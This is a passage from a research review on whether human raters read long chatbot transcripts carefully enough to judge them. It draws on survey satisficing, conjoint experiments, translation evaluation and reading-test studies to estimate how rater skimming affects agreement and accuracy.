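Skimming should work less well on a conversation than on a magazine article. Writers and editors open an article's paragraphs with the main points, but a user can mention a nut allergy at the end of a long message about something else. Duggan and Payne say that skimming won't succeed if important facts are spread randomly or evenly through the text. A rater could do better by reading all the user's messages, which are often short and contain most of the requirements, but would miss mistakes in the chatbot's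 earlier turns.

The students expected questions about the entire article, but raters just need information that might change their choice between the two replies. A rater who already leans strongly toward one reply has little reason to keep reading. *Understanding Reading Attention Distribution during Relevance Judgement* (2018), an eye-tracking study, describes a similar process in people deciding whether a document was relevant to a search. In its two-stage model, people first form a preliminary judgment and then read on with that judgment in mind.

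The rater's goal could even reverse the pattern that the students showed, because a rater who skips a shared history and goes straight to the two replies will read the least at the start of the transcript. The task instructions could influence how much of the history a rater skips. Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012), in *Adaptive browsing*, found that people spent more of their time on easier texts when time was short, but shifted toward harder ones when they had more demanding learning goals. A rater who has to check whether a reply respects everything the user asked for might therefore read more of the history than one who only has to say which reply is better.

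These are predictions, because none of these studies tracked raters as they read a chatbot transcript of several thousand words. PreferRead and OASST-ETC used short items by design, and IFLLM treated each question and answer separately. The skimming experiments used longer texts, but they were articles with a heading on every page, and the researchers imposed the time limit.

If important facts could be anywhere in the text and the rater doesn't know where to look, the chance of reading any one of them is about equal to the share of the text they read, which is 32% in the 6,000-word example. Some errors are visible only to a rater who has read two separate passages, such as a promise in one turn and a contradiction forty turns later. If the chances of reading each passage are independent, the rater will read both about 10% of the time.

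## Does survey research show that people take less care in longer tasks?

People skim when they have too little time. Survey researchers have long studied a related problem, in which people have enough time but don't make the effort.

In 1991, the survey researcher Jon Krosnick used the idea of satisficing to explain careless answers to questionnaires. A good answer requires understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment and choosing the response that matches it. Krosnick argued that people are more likely to cut these steps short when the task is hard or when they have less ability or motivation.

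A long transcript is harder to judge because the rater has more to remember and compare, and a long session can reduce motivation by making each further item seem less worth the effort. Ability can offset some of the difficulty, since a programmer will follow a long coding conversation more easily than a novice.

Krosnick distinguished two degrees of satisficing, which Rettig and Blom (2024) summarise in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps but less thoroughly than they should. In strong satisficing, they go straight from a superficial understanding of the question to an answer that looks reasonable. Rettig and Blom add that people taking online surveys can go further and answer without reading the question at all. Raters working on a web page can do the same.

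The table lists the main signs that Krosnick described, with a likely equivalent for a rater comparing transcripts.

| Degree | Sign in a survey | Likely equivalent in a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Choosing the first acceptable answer | Settling on the first adequate reply and barely considering the other |
| Weak | Agreeing with whatever a statement asserts | Believing a reply that claims to meet all the user's requirements |
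| Strong | Preferring to keep things as they are | Staying with the chatbot that seemed better earlier in the conversation |
| Strong | Giving every item in a set the same rating | Giving accuracy, tone and helpfulness the same score |
| Strong | Answering "don't know" | Calling a tie, if the form allows it |
| Strong | Choosing at random | Picking a side at random |

A single preference judgment rarely reveals any of these, because a random pick looks like a considered one. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether a rater's preference changes when the options appear in a different order, which could indicate satisficing. They also suggest repeating items in a later session. But inconsistent answers don't prove carelessness, since a careful rater may see no real difference between the two replies and still have to choose one.

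### Longer sessions

Evidence that people take less care late in a long questionnaire goes back decades. Herzog and Bachman (1981) compared a long questionnaire, which 1,050 students in nine American high schools completed in 1978, with five shorter ones given to large national samples. Students were more likely to give identical answers to most or all of a set of questions when the set was large and came late in the long questionnaire. The questionnaires weren't randomly assigned, so differences between the schools could account for part of the result.

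Identical answers also distorted correlations between questions in the same set, but had much less effect on correlations between questions in different sets. The same could happen when raters score a conversation on ten qualities. If tired raters give all ten the same score, accuracy and friendliness will seem to rise and fall together even when they don't.

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) ran a better-controlled test in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*. They told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and put blocks of related questions in random order. The same question therefore came early for some people and late for others, so differences between early and late answers couldn't be due to its content. People answered later questions faster, wrote less in reply to open questions and gave more uniform answers to questions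 arranged in grids.

Faster answers alone could be harmless, because people get used to a questionnaire's format, but practice doesn't explain the shorter written answers as easily. The equivalent for raters would be explanations of their choices that get shorter through the day. A developer could check for this in existing data.

The announced length also affected who took part. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of people started Galesic and Bosnjak's survey when told it would take 10 minutes, 65% when told 20 minutes, and 62% when told 30. People who accept a long survey may be more patient than those who decline, which would make long surveys look less harmful to answer quality than they are.

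Later studies don't all find a decline. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) cite research in which longer online surveys produced more "don't know" answers and more people quitting partway through. Hanson and colleagues describe a paper survey whose respondents left 10% of questions unanswered in the 24-page version and 6% in the 15-page version, though the shorter version may have omitted the questions people were most likely to skip. In *Data Quality in telephone surveys and the effect of questionnaire length*, Roberts, Eva and colleagues describe the evidence on length and different forms of satisficing as inconsistent.

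Hanson and colleagues found almost no effect of survey length on data quality in their own experiment. They randomly assigned 4,000 Austrian households to a 182-question version of the European Social Survey, estimated to take 35 minutes, or a 274-question version, estimated to take 50 minutes. Both took about ten minutes longer than estimated. They then compared answers to the questions that appeared in both versions.

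| Measure | Shorter version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 38% | 34% |
| Web respondents who quit partway | 13% | 12% |
| Average number of questions skipped, out of 121 | 3.20 | 3.38 |
| Variation in answers about personal values | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Only the difference in response rates was statistically significant. The questions about personal values are particularly informative because they came in the final section, after people with the longer version had answered up to 92 extra questions. Their answers were no more uniform than those of people with the shorter version, although they should have been if the extra questions had worn people down.

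This result doesn't contradict Galesic and Bosnjak's. Both of the Austrian versions were long, so care could have fallen in the first half hour and then levelled off, and the comparison would not have shown it. Respondents also had good reasons to make an effort. Every household received €5 in advance, with a voucher for €10 or €25 on completion, and the invitation came from a research institute. Krosnick's theory would predict less satisficing under those conditions.

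### Thirty choices in a row

Conjoint experiments are closer to a rater's task than questionnaires are, because people make the same kind of choice again and again instead of answering many different questions. They see two profiles side by side in a table, such as two political candidates or two hotel rooms, and choose one. Each row describes an attribute, such as a candidate's party, and the researchers assign its values at random. The researchers can then calculate an attribute's effect, meaning how much more often people choose a profile with one value than with another.

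If people stop paying attention, these effects shrink. Someone who picks at random chooses candidates from both parties equally often, so party has no effect on their choices. If a quarter of people start picking at random and the rest behave as before, an effect of 20 percentage points falls to 15.

In *Beyond the breaking point?*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) examined the number of attributes, and in a companion study they examined the number of choices. The team had about 4,900 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, choose one presidential candidate from each of 30 pairs. The tables describing the candidates had between 4 and 20 attributes, always including education and party.

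| Attribute | Effect in choice 1 | Effect in choice 2 | Effect in choice 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 18.6 points | 15.2 points | 14.0 points |
| Party | 26.3 points | 23.8 points | 23.3 points |

Most of the decline came between the first choice and the second, and the 28 choices after that made little difference. Perhaps people read the first table with some care, decided which rows mattered to them and then checked only those. The workers received $1.25 each, or about four cents a choice, so they had a strong incentive to hurry. Results were similarly stable in a sample of about 1,600 people from Survey Sampling International, a company that supplies survey respondents.

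Raters often judge more than 30 pairs, and each pair can take much longer than a conjoint choice. Judging the 60 pairs in the study of AI-written stories took over five hours at the median speed. The conjoint results are reassuring about long series of quick choices, but we can't assume they apply to a full day of reading.

Stable effects also don't prove that people kept reading the whole table. A person who looks only at the party row all 30 times will still show a strong, steady effect of party. The effect of education stayed fairly steady too, so people as a group were using more than one row, but many could still have ignored most of the table.

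### Longer items

To test the effect of item length, Bansak and colleagues had to add material without changing the meaning of what was already there. If a table gives only a candidate's party, people may use it to guess the candidate's views on health care. Adding a row about health care then makes party matter less, even to someone who reads everything. The researchers call this masking.

The researchers solved this by adding "filler" attributes that people didn't connect with the important ones. In a preliminary survey, they showed people the four core attributes of a candidate and asked them to guess others, such as the name of the candidate's elementary school. If the core attributes barely affected people's guesses about an attribute, the researchers accepted it as a filler. Only five candidate attributes passed, so for longer tables the researchers added untested ones that seemed equally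 unrelated.

In the main experiments, each person made 15 choices. The candidate tables had 0 to 35 fillers, mostly irrelevant to the choice. The hotel tables had 0 to 18 fillers that guests might care about, such as the material of the pillows. The next table compares the effects without fillers to those in longer tables. For the Mechanical Turk candidate results, it uses the lowest estimate at any length.

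| Attribute and sample | No fillers | Longer table | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's party, Mechanical Turk | 19.8 points | 14.7 points (lowest) | 26% |
| Position on same-sex marriage, Mechanical Turk | 22.8 points | 19.0 points (lowest) | 17% |
| Candidate's party, Survey Sampling International | 19.7 points | 14.6 points (25 fillers) | 26% |
| Position on same-sex marriage, Survey Sampling International | 19.0 points | 12.2 points (35 fillers) | 36% |
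| Hotel with ocean view, Mechanical Turk | 17.5 points | 8.2 points (18 fillers) | 53% |
| Hotel with free internet, Mechanical Turk | 30.3 points | 13.1 points (18 fillers) | 57% |

Using the lowest of many estimates exaggerates the decline a little, because chance alone will make some estimates low. People plainly didn't give up on the candidate tables. Even in a table with 35 fillers, which has 39 rows and 78 entries, they favored candidates who shared their party or their views.

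The hotel effects fell by more than half, but not necessarily because people paid less attention. A perfectly attentive guest might give each hotel one point for an ocean view and one point for every other attractive feature, then pick the hotel with the higher total, or flip a coin if they tie. With no other features, this guest always picks the hotel with the ocean view. With four other features assigned at random, the guest picks that hotel 75% of the time, and with 18, only 63%. The view is still worth one point, but the other features outweigh it more often.

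Bansak and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. People also rated each hotel separately, and the effects on those ratings fell in much the same way. Under a simple points system they wouldn't have fallen, because an ocean view would add one point to a hotel's rating however many other features it had. But people may use a rating scale differently when they have more to consider, so the experiment can't fully separate inattention from sensible weighing. The candidate fillers measure inattention more clearly, and their effect was smaller.

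The hotel effects shrank by similar proportions, so the attributes stayed in the same order of importance. Bansak and colleagues take this as good news for researchers, who mainly want to know which attributes matter most. If long transcripts affected raters in the same way, it would be good news for developers too. Reward models would learn from preferences that were weaker but still favored the right response, and additional raters could make up for much of the noise.

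However, the design of the tables may have produced this even decline. The researchers randomized the order of the rows, so if people read only the top ten, each attribute would go unread equally often and all the effects would shrink together. A transcript has a fixed order, so raters who skip the middle all miss the same things, and their errors won't average out.

### When the extra material is prose

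Rettig and Blom varied the length of a passage that people had to read from beginning to end. The experiment was in the middle of a 20- to 25-minute survey of about 4,000 people in Germany. The passage introduced a question about leaving the European Union and contained an instruction, near its end, to click on a logo instead of answering. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four lengths, ranging from 58 to 347 words.

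| Length of passage | Followed the instruction | Average time on the page |
|---|---|---|
| 58 words | 79.4% | 33.5 seconds |
| About 120 words | 64.9% | 49.5 seconds |
| About 180 words | 57.5% | 65.7 seconds |
| 347 words | 41.1% | 86.0 seconds |

Barely half as many people followed the instruction in the longest passage as in the shortest. Not everyone who missed it was careless. Some may have read most of the passage and stopped just before the instruction, and others may already have known how they would vote.

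The times in this experiment also show that averages can hide skimming. People who followed the instruction spent longer on longer passages, while those who missed it spent about the same time whatever the length. The average across both groups was about 18 extra seconds for every 100 extra words, not far below the 25 seconds that full reading takes in English. A developer who saw only that average might wrongly conclude that everyone had read most of the text. Developers who log times should therefore look at their spread across raters as well as the average.

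The difference between this result and the candidate experiment's is surprising, because the text was only 347 words long and the table had 39 rows. The percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because one study recorded whether people noticed a particular instruction and the other recorded whether attributes influenced their choices. In the candidate experiment, people could skip many rows and still choose the candidate they preferred.

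Tables are also easier to use selectively. Each row has a label, so people can find what they care about and ignore irrelevant details, such as the candidate's elementary school. The two options are side by side, which makes differences easy to spot, and each entry makes sense without the others. For the user with a nut allergy, a table could have a row labeled "contains nuts", with "yes" under one recipe and "no" under the other. In a transcript, the rater has to find the allergy in an early message, remember it and realize that it rules out an almond cake.

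Prose is therefore the better guide to transcripts, but the passages in the German experiment were far shorter than a long conversation, so extending the decline to thousands of words would be guesswork. Survey respondents can also easily dismiss the introduction to a question as unnecessary, whereas raters know they are supposed to judge the conversation.

Developers could adapt the filler method to test how conversation length affects raters. They could start with a short conversation and two replies, one of which ignores something important the user said. Different raters would see the same conversation with 0, 10 or 40 added turns on subjects unrelated to either reply. If raters choose the flawed reply more often as the conversation grows, the added length is responsible. Adding turns, unlike cutting them, leaves every rater with the information needed to choose correctly.

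### Are paid raters more careful?

Paid raters may be more careful than survey respondents. They usually have guidelines, sometimes have relevant expertise and can lose work if caught being careless. In the candidate experiment, the core attributes predicted Mechanical Turk workers' choices better than the Survey Sampling International group's. Bansak and colleagues say this is consistent with the workers paying more attention, though the two groups may have had different preferences.

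Experience can also make people less careful. In the German survey, newly recruited members had about 1.6 times the odds of following the instruction as members who had been on the panel for four to six years, after the researchers accounted for age, education and other differences. Experienced members may have learned that they could usually answer without reading the introduction. A rater who has judged hundreds of conversations could similarly learn that they can usually choose without reading the early turns, especially if most choices depend on the final replies.

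Raters also have a harder job than survey respondents in some ways. Respondents mostly report their own opinions, such as which candidate they prefer, so there is usually no wrong answer. Raters have to judge how well a reply served someone else, often on an unfamiliar subject. Bored respondents can also usually quit without losing much, which removes some of the least motivated people from the results. A rater who quits may lose a day's pay, so a tired rater has a reason to keep submitting judgments.

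## Do raters agree less as conversations grow longer?

Experiments have found both lower and higher agreement on longer conversations, and the direction depends a lot on the question raters have to answer. Raters who skim or guess should match one another less often, so agreement should fall if people take less care over longer conversations. But a longer conversation also gives raters more evidence, which can lead them to the same answer.

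### The same replies with more or less history

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke ran the most direct test in *Context Does Matter* (2024). They picked one of the recommender's replies from each of 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and showed it to raters with zero, three or seven earlier messages. Three raters judged each reply in each condition. The replies were the same in every condition, so any real difference in agreement came from the history.

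Some raters judged relevance by answering yes or no to whether the film matched the user's request. Others also saw the user's next message and rated usefulness on a three-point scale.

| Earlier messages shown | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The rise for relevance makes sense because users mostly said what they wanted near the start. A rater who sees only a recommendation for *Toy Story* has to guess whether the user asked for a cartoon or a thriller.

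Raters who didn't see the conversation history called more replies relevant and useful than raters who did. Siro and colleagues suggest this was because the raters without the history had no evidence against the replies. A rater who skips the history of a long transcript is in much the same position.

Usefulness followed a different pattern because raters could see how the user responded. With no history, a reply such as "I'll watch it" is enough to judge the recommendation useful. With the full history, that reply can conflict with something earlier. In some conversations, the recommender repeated a film that the user had already seen or mentioned, and the user then said they planned to watch it. Some raters may have relied on the history and others on the user's reply, or some may have overlooked the earlier message. Kappa would fall in either case, so we can't tell from it whether raters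 weighed the evidence differently or didn't read it all.

These differences are small. If raters said yes and no equally often, two raters with a kappa of 0.53 agreed on about 31 of the 40 replies, and two with a kappa of 0.70 agreed on 34. The drop for usefulness is also about three replies, assuming raters used the three options equally often. The researchers tested whether each kappa was better than chance, but did not report testing whether the kappas differed from each other.

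The generous guessing may also have lowered kappa by itself. As an invented example, suppose that raters without history call 80% of replies relevant, raters with full history call 50% relevant, and two raters in either group agree on 85% of replies. Chance agreement is then 68% without history and 50% with it, so the kappas are 0.53 and 0.70, the same as in the table. Kappa can therefore rise even when raters don't agree more often.

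A much bigger problem was that raters who agreed well with each other could still reach different verdicts from raters shown a different amount of history. Siro and colleagues combined the three ratings of each reply by majority vote and compared the results across conditions. Raters with no history and raters with full history reached the same verdict on 61% of replies for relevance, but on only 15% for usefulness. Random picks from three options would match about a third of the time.

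If each reply has one right label, at most one of two differing labels can be right. The two sets of usefulness labels can therefore average at most 57% correct, even though agreement between raters within each set had kappas of 0.64 and 0.56. The researchers had no ratings from the original users, so they couldn't check which set was better.

The conversations in this experiment were very short. Messages averaged 14 words, so even seven of them came to about 100 words, which takes 25 seconds to read. The experiment shows how raters perform when they lack information, but it barely tests whether they can cope with a lot of it. A rater given 10,000 words of history could have everything needed to judge relevance and still do no better than raters who saw no history.

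### Single messages and whole conversations

Other researchers have compared agreement on short and long items without holding the content constant. In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) built a test of AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Some items contained one student question, and others a conversation with five to eight student messages. Undergraduates checked whether the items were scientifically sound and realistic. Doctoral students and paid online workers checked whether each item posed the teaching risk assigned to it, such as leading the tutor to give away the answer.

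The table shows Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for groups of raters, averaged over the three subjects.

| Raters | Single question | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Doctoral students | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Agreement was 0.03 to 0.06 lower for conversations in every subject and every group. The difference in agreement between doctoral students and online workers, who did nearly the same task, was about as large.

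Hazra and colleagues think that the raters disagreed about when a problem began. An early hint can look like good teaching or like the first step towards giving the answer away. Rushing seems a less likely explanation, since the undergraduates spent about six minutes on a conversation and two and a half on a single question. But the conversations were not longer versions of the single questions. They were separate items written to escalate gradually, so they may have been harder to judge for reasons other than length.

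*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings of individual replies with ratings of whole conversations. People asked for information they actually wanted, and a human assistant posing as an AI system looked it up. The conversations averaged 8.3 messages. Afterwards, three outside raters read each conversation and estimated how satisfied the user was with each reply, and then with the whole conversation.

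The raters read everything before rating anything, so the amount of reading was the same for both judgments. The judgments differed in how much the raters had to sum up in one score. A rater scoring a whole conversation has to decide, for example, how much one useless answer matters among several good ones.

The raters' initial agreement on the full five-point scale was slightly below chance, partly because they often couldn't tell "satisfied" from "very satisfied". The next table combines those two grades. It also shows the results after the researchers sent disputed items back to the raters, who first reviewed them alone, then saw one another's original ratings, and finally met to discuss the whole conversations. The last two columns show how often the raters' median score matched the user's own rating.

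| Stage | Kappa, replies | Kappa, conversations | Matched user, replies | Matched user, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.19 | 0.12 | 68% | 62% |
| After reviewing alone | 0.31 | 0.33 | 70% | 62% |
| After seeing others' ratings | 0.44 | 0.48 | 70% | 64% |
| After discussion | – | 0.99 | – | 63% |

Raters initially agreed less about whole conversations than about individual replies, but the gap disappeared after they reconsidered their ratings. Agreement was almost certain to rise, because they reconsidered only disputed items and knew that someone had disagreed with them. But it rose more for conversations than for replies, so some of the original disagreement may have come from raters forming their overall judgments too quickly.

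The last column is more worrying. Discussion raised the raters' kappa for whole conversations from 0.12 to 0.99, but their match with the users they were supposed to represent hardly improved.

When outside raters differed widely from the user, they were usually too generous. Chu and colleagues looked at 33 conversations where the ratings differed by at least two grades, and the user was less satisfied in 29 of them. The most common complaint was that an answer was too short to be useful. Like the raters who saw no history in the film experiment, outside raters may give a reply the benefit of the doubt when they don't know what the user needed.

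### What translation researchers found

Machine translation evaluators have faced a similar choice between judging sentences and judging whole documents. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz et al., 2021) analysed ratings of news translations from two annual competitions. Raters scored every sentence from 0 to 100 and then gave the document one score. In 2019 they saw one sentence at a time before seeing the full document, while in 2020 the whole document stayed on the screen.

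The researchers counted two scores as agreeing if they were within 15 points of each other.

| What the raters scored | Kappa, 2019 | Kappa, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Its sentences, averaged | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Agreement was lower for document scores in both years, which fits translation researcher Sheila Castilho's 2020 comparison of the two methods. But averaging accounts for some of the gap. A rater's slips affect an average of 20 scores less than they affect a single overall score. Averages also tend to cluster in a narrower range, so two averages more often fall within 15 points of each other. The kappa that Grundkiewicz and colleagues used doesn't correct for that, because it treats chance scores as spread evenly from 1 to 100.

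With the 2020 layout, raters agreed less as documents got longer. In 2019, agreement levelled off among the longest documents. Long documents here had more than about 25 sentences, or perhaps 500 words. This is some of the more direct evidence that agreement declines with length, but long articles may also cover harder subjects, and even the longest were much shorter than a long chatbot transcript.

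The 2020 raters don't seem to have rushed the long documents. They spent 12 minutes on those with more than 20 sentences, compared with about 7 minutes in 2019. They sped up within each document, taking 86 seconds over the first three sentences and 51 seconds over the last three. The researchers attribute this to raters having already read ahead and remembered the context, although tiredness would produce the same pattern. Raters took only six seconds to give the overall score, so they must have relied largely on memory.

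Keeping the document in view seems to have raised agreement for documents and lowered it for averaged sentences between 2019 and 2020. The translations and translation systems also differed between the two years, so the layout may not have been responsible. But *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar pattern within a single study, where raters with document context agreed less about individual passages and more about whole documents than they did without it. After the researchers adjusted for personal scoring styles, Krippendorff's alpha for documents was 0.23 with context and 0.13 to 0.15 without it.

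Perhaps raters with more context notice different problems in a particular sentence, such as a name translated two ways or a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. Their overall impressions can still converge. For chatbot transcripts, more history could then increase agreement about which conversation was better while reducing agreement about which turn went wrong.

An alpha of 0.23 is still low, but careless raters aren't necessarily the cause. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), raters compared machine translations with professional ones. They missed only 1 of 40 spam items planted among the documents and 5 of 128 among the sentences. Yet in three of the four conditions, their agreement was below 0.3, the typical kappa for ranking translations. The researchers attributed this partly to the machine translations being good enough to be hard to tell from the professional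 ones.

### Why a longer sample can help

If one chatbot is worse than another throughout a conversation, a rater who reads more of it gets more chances to notice. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) used this idea to rank chatbots in *Spot The Bot*. They had chatbots talk to each other, mixed in some conversations between people, and asked raters to label each speaker as human, bot or unsure. Different raters saw different amounts of the same conversation. For small talk, raters saw the first two, three or five exchanges (one message from each side).

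The table shows how often raters took each chatbot for a human.

| Chatbot | 2 exchanges | 3 exchanges | 5 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on GPT-2 | 30% | 34% | 22% |
| Based on BERT | 22% | 21% | 15% |
| Older neural network | 20% | 17% | 11% |
| Deliberately weak model | 11% | 11% | 4% |

The third exchange made little difference, but by the fifth, every chatbot fooled fewer raters. We would expect this if each exchange carries some risk of a giveaway. A chatbot that makes an obvious slip in 20% of its exchanges has a 36% chance of slipping at least once over two exchanges and a 67% chance over five.

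The gap between the better and worse chatbots also widened as conversations grew longer. Excluding ties, raters found the GPT-2 chatbot more human than its opponent in 75% of comparisons after two exchanges and 81% after five. The older neural network's share fell from 46% to 34%.

However, the longer sample also produced more ties, even though it revealed more about each chatbot. Both chatbots got the same label in 72% of comparisons after two exchanges and in 81% after five, because by then raters had usually recognized both as chatbots. The same could happen with long transcripts if raters check only whether a chatbot made a serious mistake. Given enough turns, both chatbots will probably have made one, and raters then need to compare how bad the mistakes were.

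Deriu and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between raters across segment lengths. Agreement depended much more on the quality of the chatbot. When one of the two raters labelled the weakest chatbot a bot, the other did too in 85% of cases, compared with 38% for the most convincing chatbot.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar effect for long written answers. Experts agreed substantially more when the researchers restricted the analysis to three systems of clearly different quality. So if a new model is much better than the old one in short chats but only slightly better in long ones, agreement will fall with length even if every rater reads every word.

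The longest samples in *Spot The Bot* had ten messages, and raters took about 26 seconds over each small-talk conversation, so they had little reason to skip anything. An earlier version of the task hints at what happens when raters do skip. It let them open one turn at a time and stop whenever they liked, with a bonus for the highest score and a penalty for each turn opened. Some raters always decided after a single exchange, which produced more or less random labels, and others always opened the whole conversation. The researchers dropped this version as unreliable.

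### How many turns does a rater need to read?

A simple model shows how the two effects of length can combine. Suppose a rater compares two chatbots, one of which is slightly better in every turn. Each turn gives the rater an impression of which is better. These impressions vary randomly, but on average they favour the better chatbot by 0.3 standard deviations.

The rater adds up the impressions. After n turns, the total lean towards the better chatbot is 0.3 × n, while the random part has grown only by the square root of n, because lucky and unlucky impressions partly cancel. The chance of picking the better chatbot is therefore

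P(correct) = Φ(0.3 × √n)

where Φ is the normal probability, meaning the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For four turns, 0.3 × √4 is 0.6, and 73% of a bell curve lies below 0.6.

If two raters' random impressions are independent, the chance that they agree is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. The kappas below assume that the better chatbot is equally likely to be on either side of the screen.

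| Turns in the conversation | Turns read | Rater is right | Two raters agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 73% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 16 | 16 | 88% | 80% | 0.59 |
| 16 | 6 | 77% | 64% | 0.29 |

Raters who read all 16 turns do much better than raters who have only four to read. Raters who read just six of the 16 lose most of that advantage, but they are still slightly more accurate than the raters with the short conversation, and they agree with each other more. A rise in kappa from 0.20 to 0.29 as conversations get longer therefore doesn't show that raters are reading them in full, because in this example kappa rises that much even though raters skip ten of the 16 turns.

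The model relies on several generous assumptions:

- Every turn is equally informative.
- A mistaken impression in one turn doesn't affect the next.
- The rater remembers every impression and gives them all equal weight.
- The two raters don't share any errors.

Real raters violate at least the third assumption. In the translation competitions, overall scores followed the last five sentences of a document slightly more closely than the first five. If raters made the same errors, their agreement would also be higher than the model's figures, but they would be no more accurate.

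The first assumption matters most. In the dessert example, all the useful information about the allergy is in one message. A rater who reads six of 16 messages at random sees it 37.5% of the time. If the rater guesses whenever they don't see it, they will be right 69% of the time, compared with 100% for a rater who reads everything. A rater who read all of a four-turn conversation would always see the message, so the longer conversation lowers accuracy in this example.

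The model also doesn't apply well to the most common rating task, in which raters compare two replies to the same conversation history. Extra turns of history are the same for both replies, so they help raters judge which chatbot is better only if they contain something that a good reply should take into account.

### Longer conversations are also different conversations

In practice, long conversations differ from short ones in content as well as in number of turns. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 either answer a question immediately or ask three, five or seven follow-up questions first, which produced conversations of 2 to 16 messages. The 24 users scored their own conversations, and nine Mechanical Turk workers then scored each one as outsiders.

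The table gives average scores out of five for questions people tend to enjoy discussing, such as what to do when you feel lost in life.

| Follow-up questions | User's satisfaction | Helpfulness, outside raters | Freedom from repetition, outside raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | 3.96 | 3.80 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 4.08 | 3.68 |
| 7 | 4.33 | 3.89 | 3.57 |

Outside raters found the longest conversations the most repetitive. The researchers didn't report agreement, but if it had differed between the short and long conversations, they couldn't have told whether length or repetition was the reason. Repetition could lower agreement by boring raters into skimming, or raise it by giving skimmers a second chance to catch the same information.

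Users and outside raters also disagreed about conversations with seven questions, which users found the most satisfying and outsiders rated the least helpful. This could easily be chance, since each figure in that row comes from only 12 conversations and the outsiders' helpfulness scores all fall within 0.2 points of one another. But the disagreement could also be real, because users may value being asked about their own situation in a way that outsiders don't.

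The outsiders may also not have read everything. Huang and colleagues paid a flat $0.20 per conversation, based on an estimate of 70 seconds. A rater can read about 280 words in that time, with none left to answer the six required questions. Some of the chatbot's final answers alone were close to 200 words. A rater in a hurry would quickly notice that the chatbot kept asking questions, but could easily miss how the user's replies had improved the advice at the end.

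## How often does hurried or partial reading lead to the wrong judgment?

Researchers can seldom count raters' errors directly because chatbot comparisons rarely have known correct answers. The closest substitute is a reading test that gives some people time to read a long text and others only a glimpse of it.

### Forty seconds with 4,000 words

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a test of this kind, built to measure how well AI models understand long documents. Most of the passages are science fiction stories and magazine articles. The passages average roughly 4,000 words and take about 17 minutes to read. Freelance writers, many with a background in literature or teaching, wrote multiple-choice questions with four options each.

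The researchers then recruited 45 people on Mechanical Turk who had passed a reading test that most applicants failed. These people answered questions under two sets of rules:

- In the untimed version, they read a whole passage and answered 20 questions about it. With some extra questions about the quality of each item, this took 50 to 60 minutes.
- In the timed version, they read one question and its options for as long as they liked. The passage then appeared for 40 seconds, during which they could skim it or search for keywords. After it disappeared, they had five seconds left to answer.

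Forty seconds is enough to read about 160 words, or 4% of an average passage.

| Readers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| Individuals, timed | 48.2% |
| Individuals, untimed | 91.2% |
| Majority of three new readers, untimed | 93.5% |

Individual readers were therefore wrong about 9% of the time with the full text and 52% of the time with a glimpse. The 91.2% slightly overstates their accuracy, because their own answers helped determine which option counted as correct. The new readers in the last row did not influence the correct answers, but their result combines three people's answers, which removes some individual mistakes.

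The timed readers were trying to answer correctly. They earned a bonus for each correct answer, and they got 83.8% of a set of easy planted questions right, such as who spoke a particular line. Their accuracy rose with practice from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned better ways to search, but they still got about four in ten questions wrong.

A rater usually chooses between two replies, not four options, so a guess is more likely to be right. If a reader either knows the answer or guesses at random, one who scores 48.2% with four options knows the answer 31% of the time. With two options, the same reader would be wrong 35% of the time. A reader who scores 91.2% with four options would be wrong only about 6% of the time with two. This conversion is rough, because real readers can often rule out some options without knowing the answer.

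### Questions written to defeat skimming

Pang and colleagues call the 49.9% of questions that most timed readers got wrong the hard subset. Citing this subset as evidence that skimmers fail on hard questions would be circular, because it is defined by the timed readers' failure. Its size is also unsurprising. If every timed reader had a 48.2% chance of answering each question correctly, most readers in a group of five would be wrong on about 53% of questions by chance. Some questions must have landed in the subset because of an unlucky group of readers. But new untimed readers also found the subset harder, answering 89.1% of its questions correctly compared with 97.0% of the rest.

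The writers also earned an extra $1.20 for each question that untimed readers answered correctly and most timed readers didn't, which gave them a reason to write questions that skimmers would miss. An ordinary set of questions about the same passages would probably have produced fewer errors.

It is also unclear how much the 40 seconds of reading helped. One AI model in the study got 43.3% of questions right from the question and options alone. The timed readers may also have gotten many of their correct answers by picking the option that sounded most plausible. A rater who skips the history and picks the more sensible-looking reply is doing something similar.

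Raters could do worse than these timed readers, who knew the question before the passage appeared and could search for a name or phrase. A rater comparing two dessert recipes doesn't know to search for an allergy.

Many comparisons don't depend on anything far back in the transcript. Suppose that hurried raters are wrong 35% of the time when the choice depends on an early detail and 6% of the time otherwise. If 10% of comparisons depend on an early detail, the overall error rate is about 9%. If half do, it is about 20%. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might be satisfied, even though raters misjudged 35% of the comparisons that tested whether the chatbot remembered the conversation.

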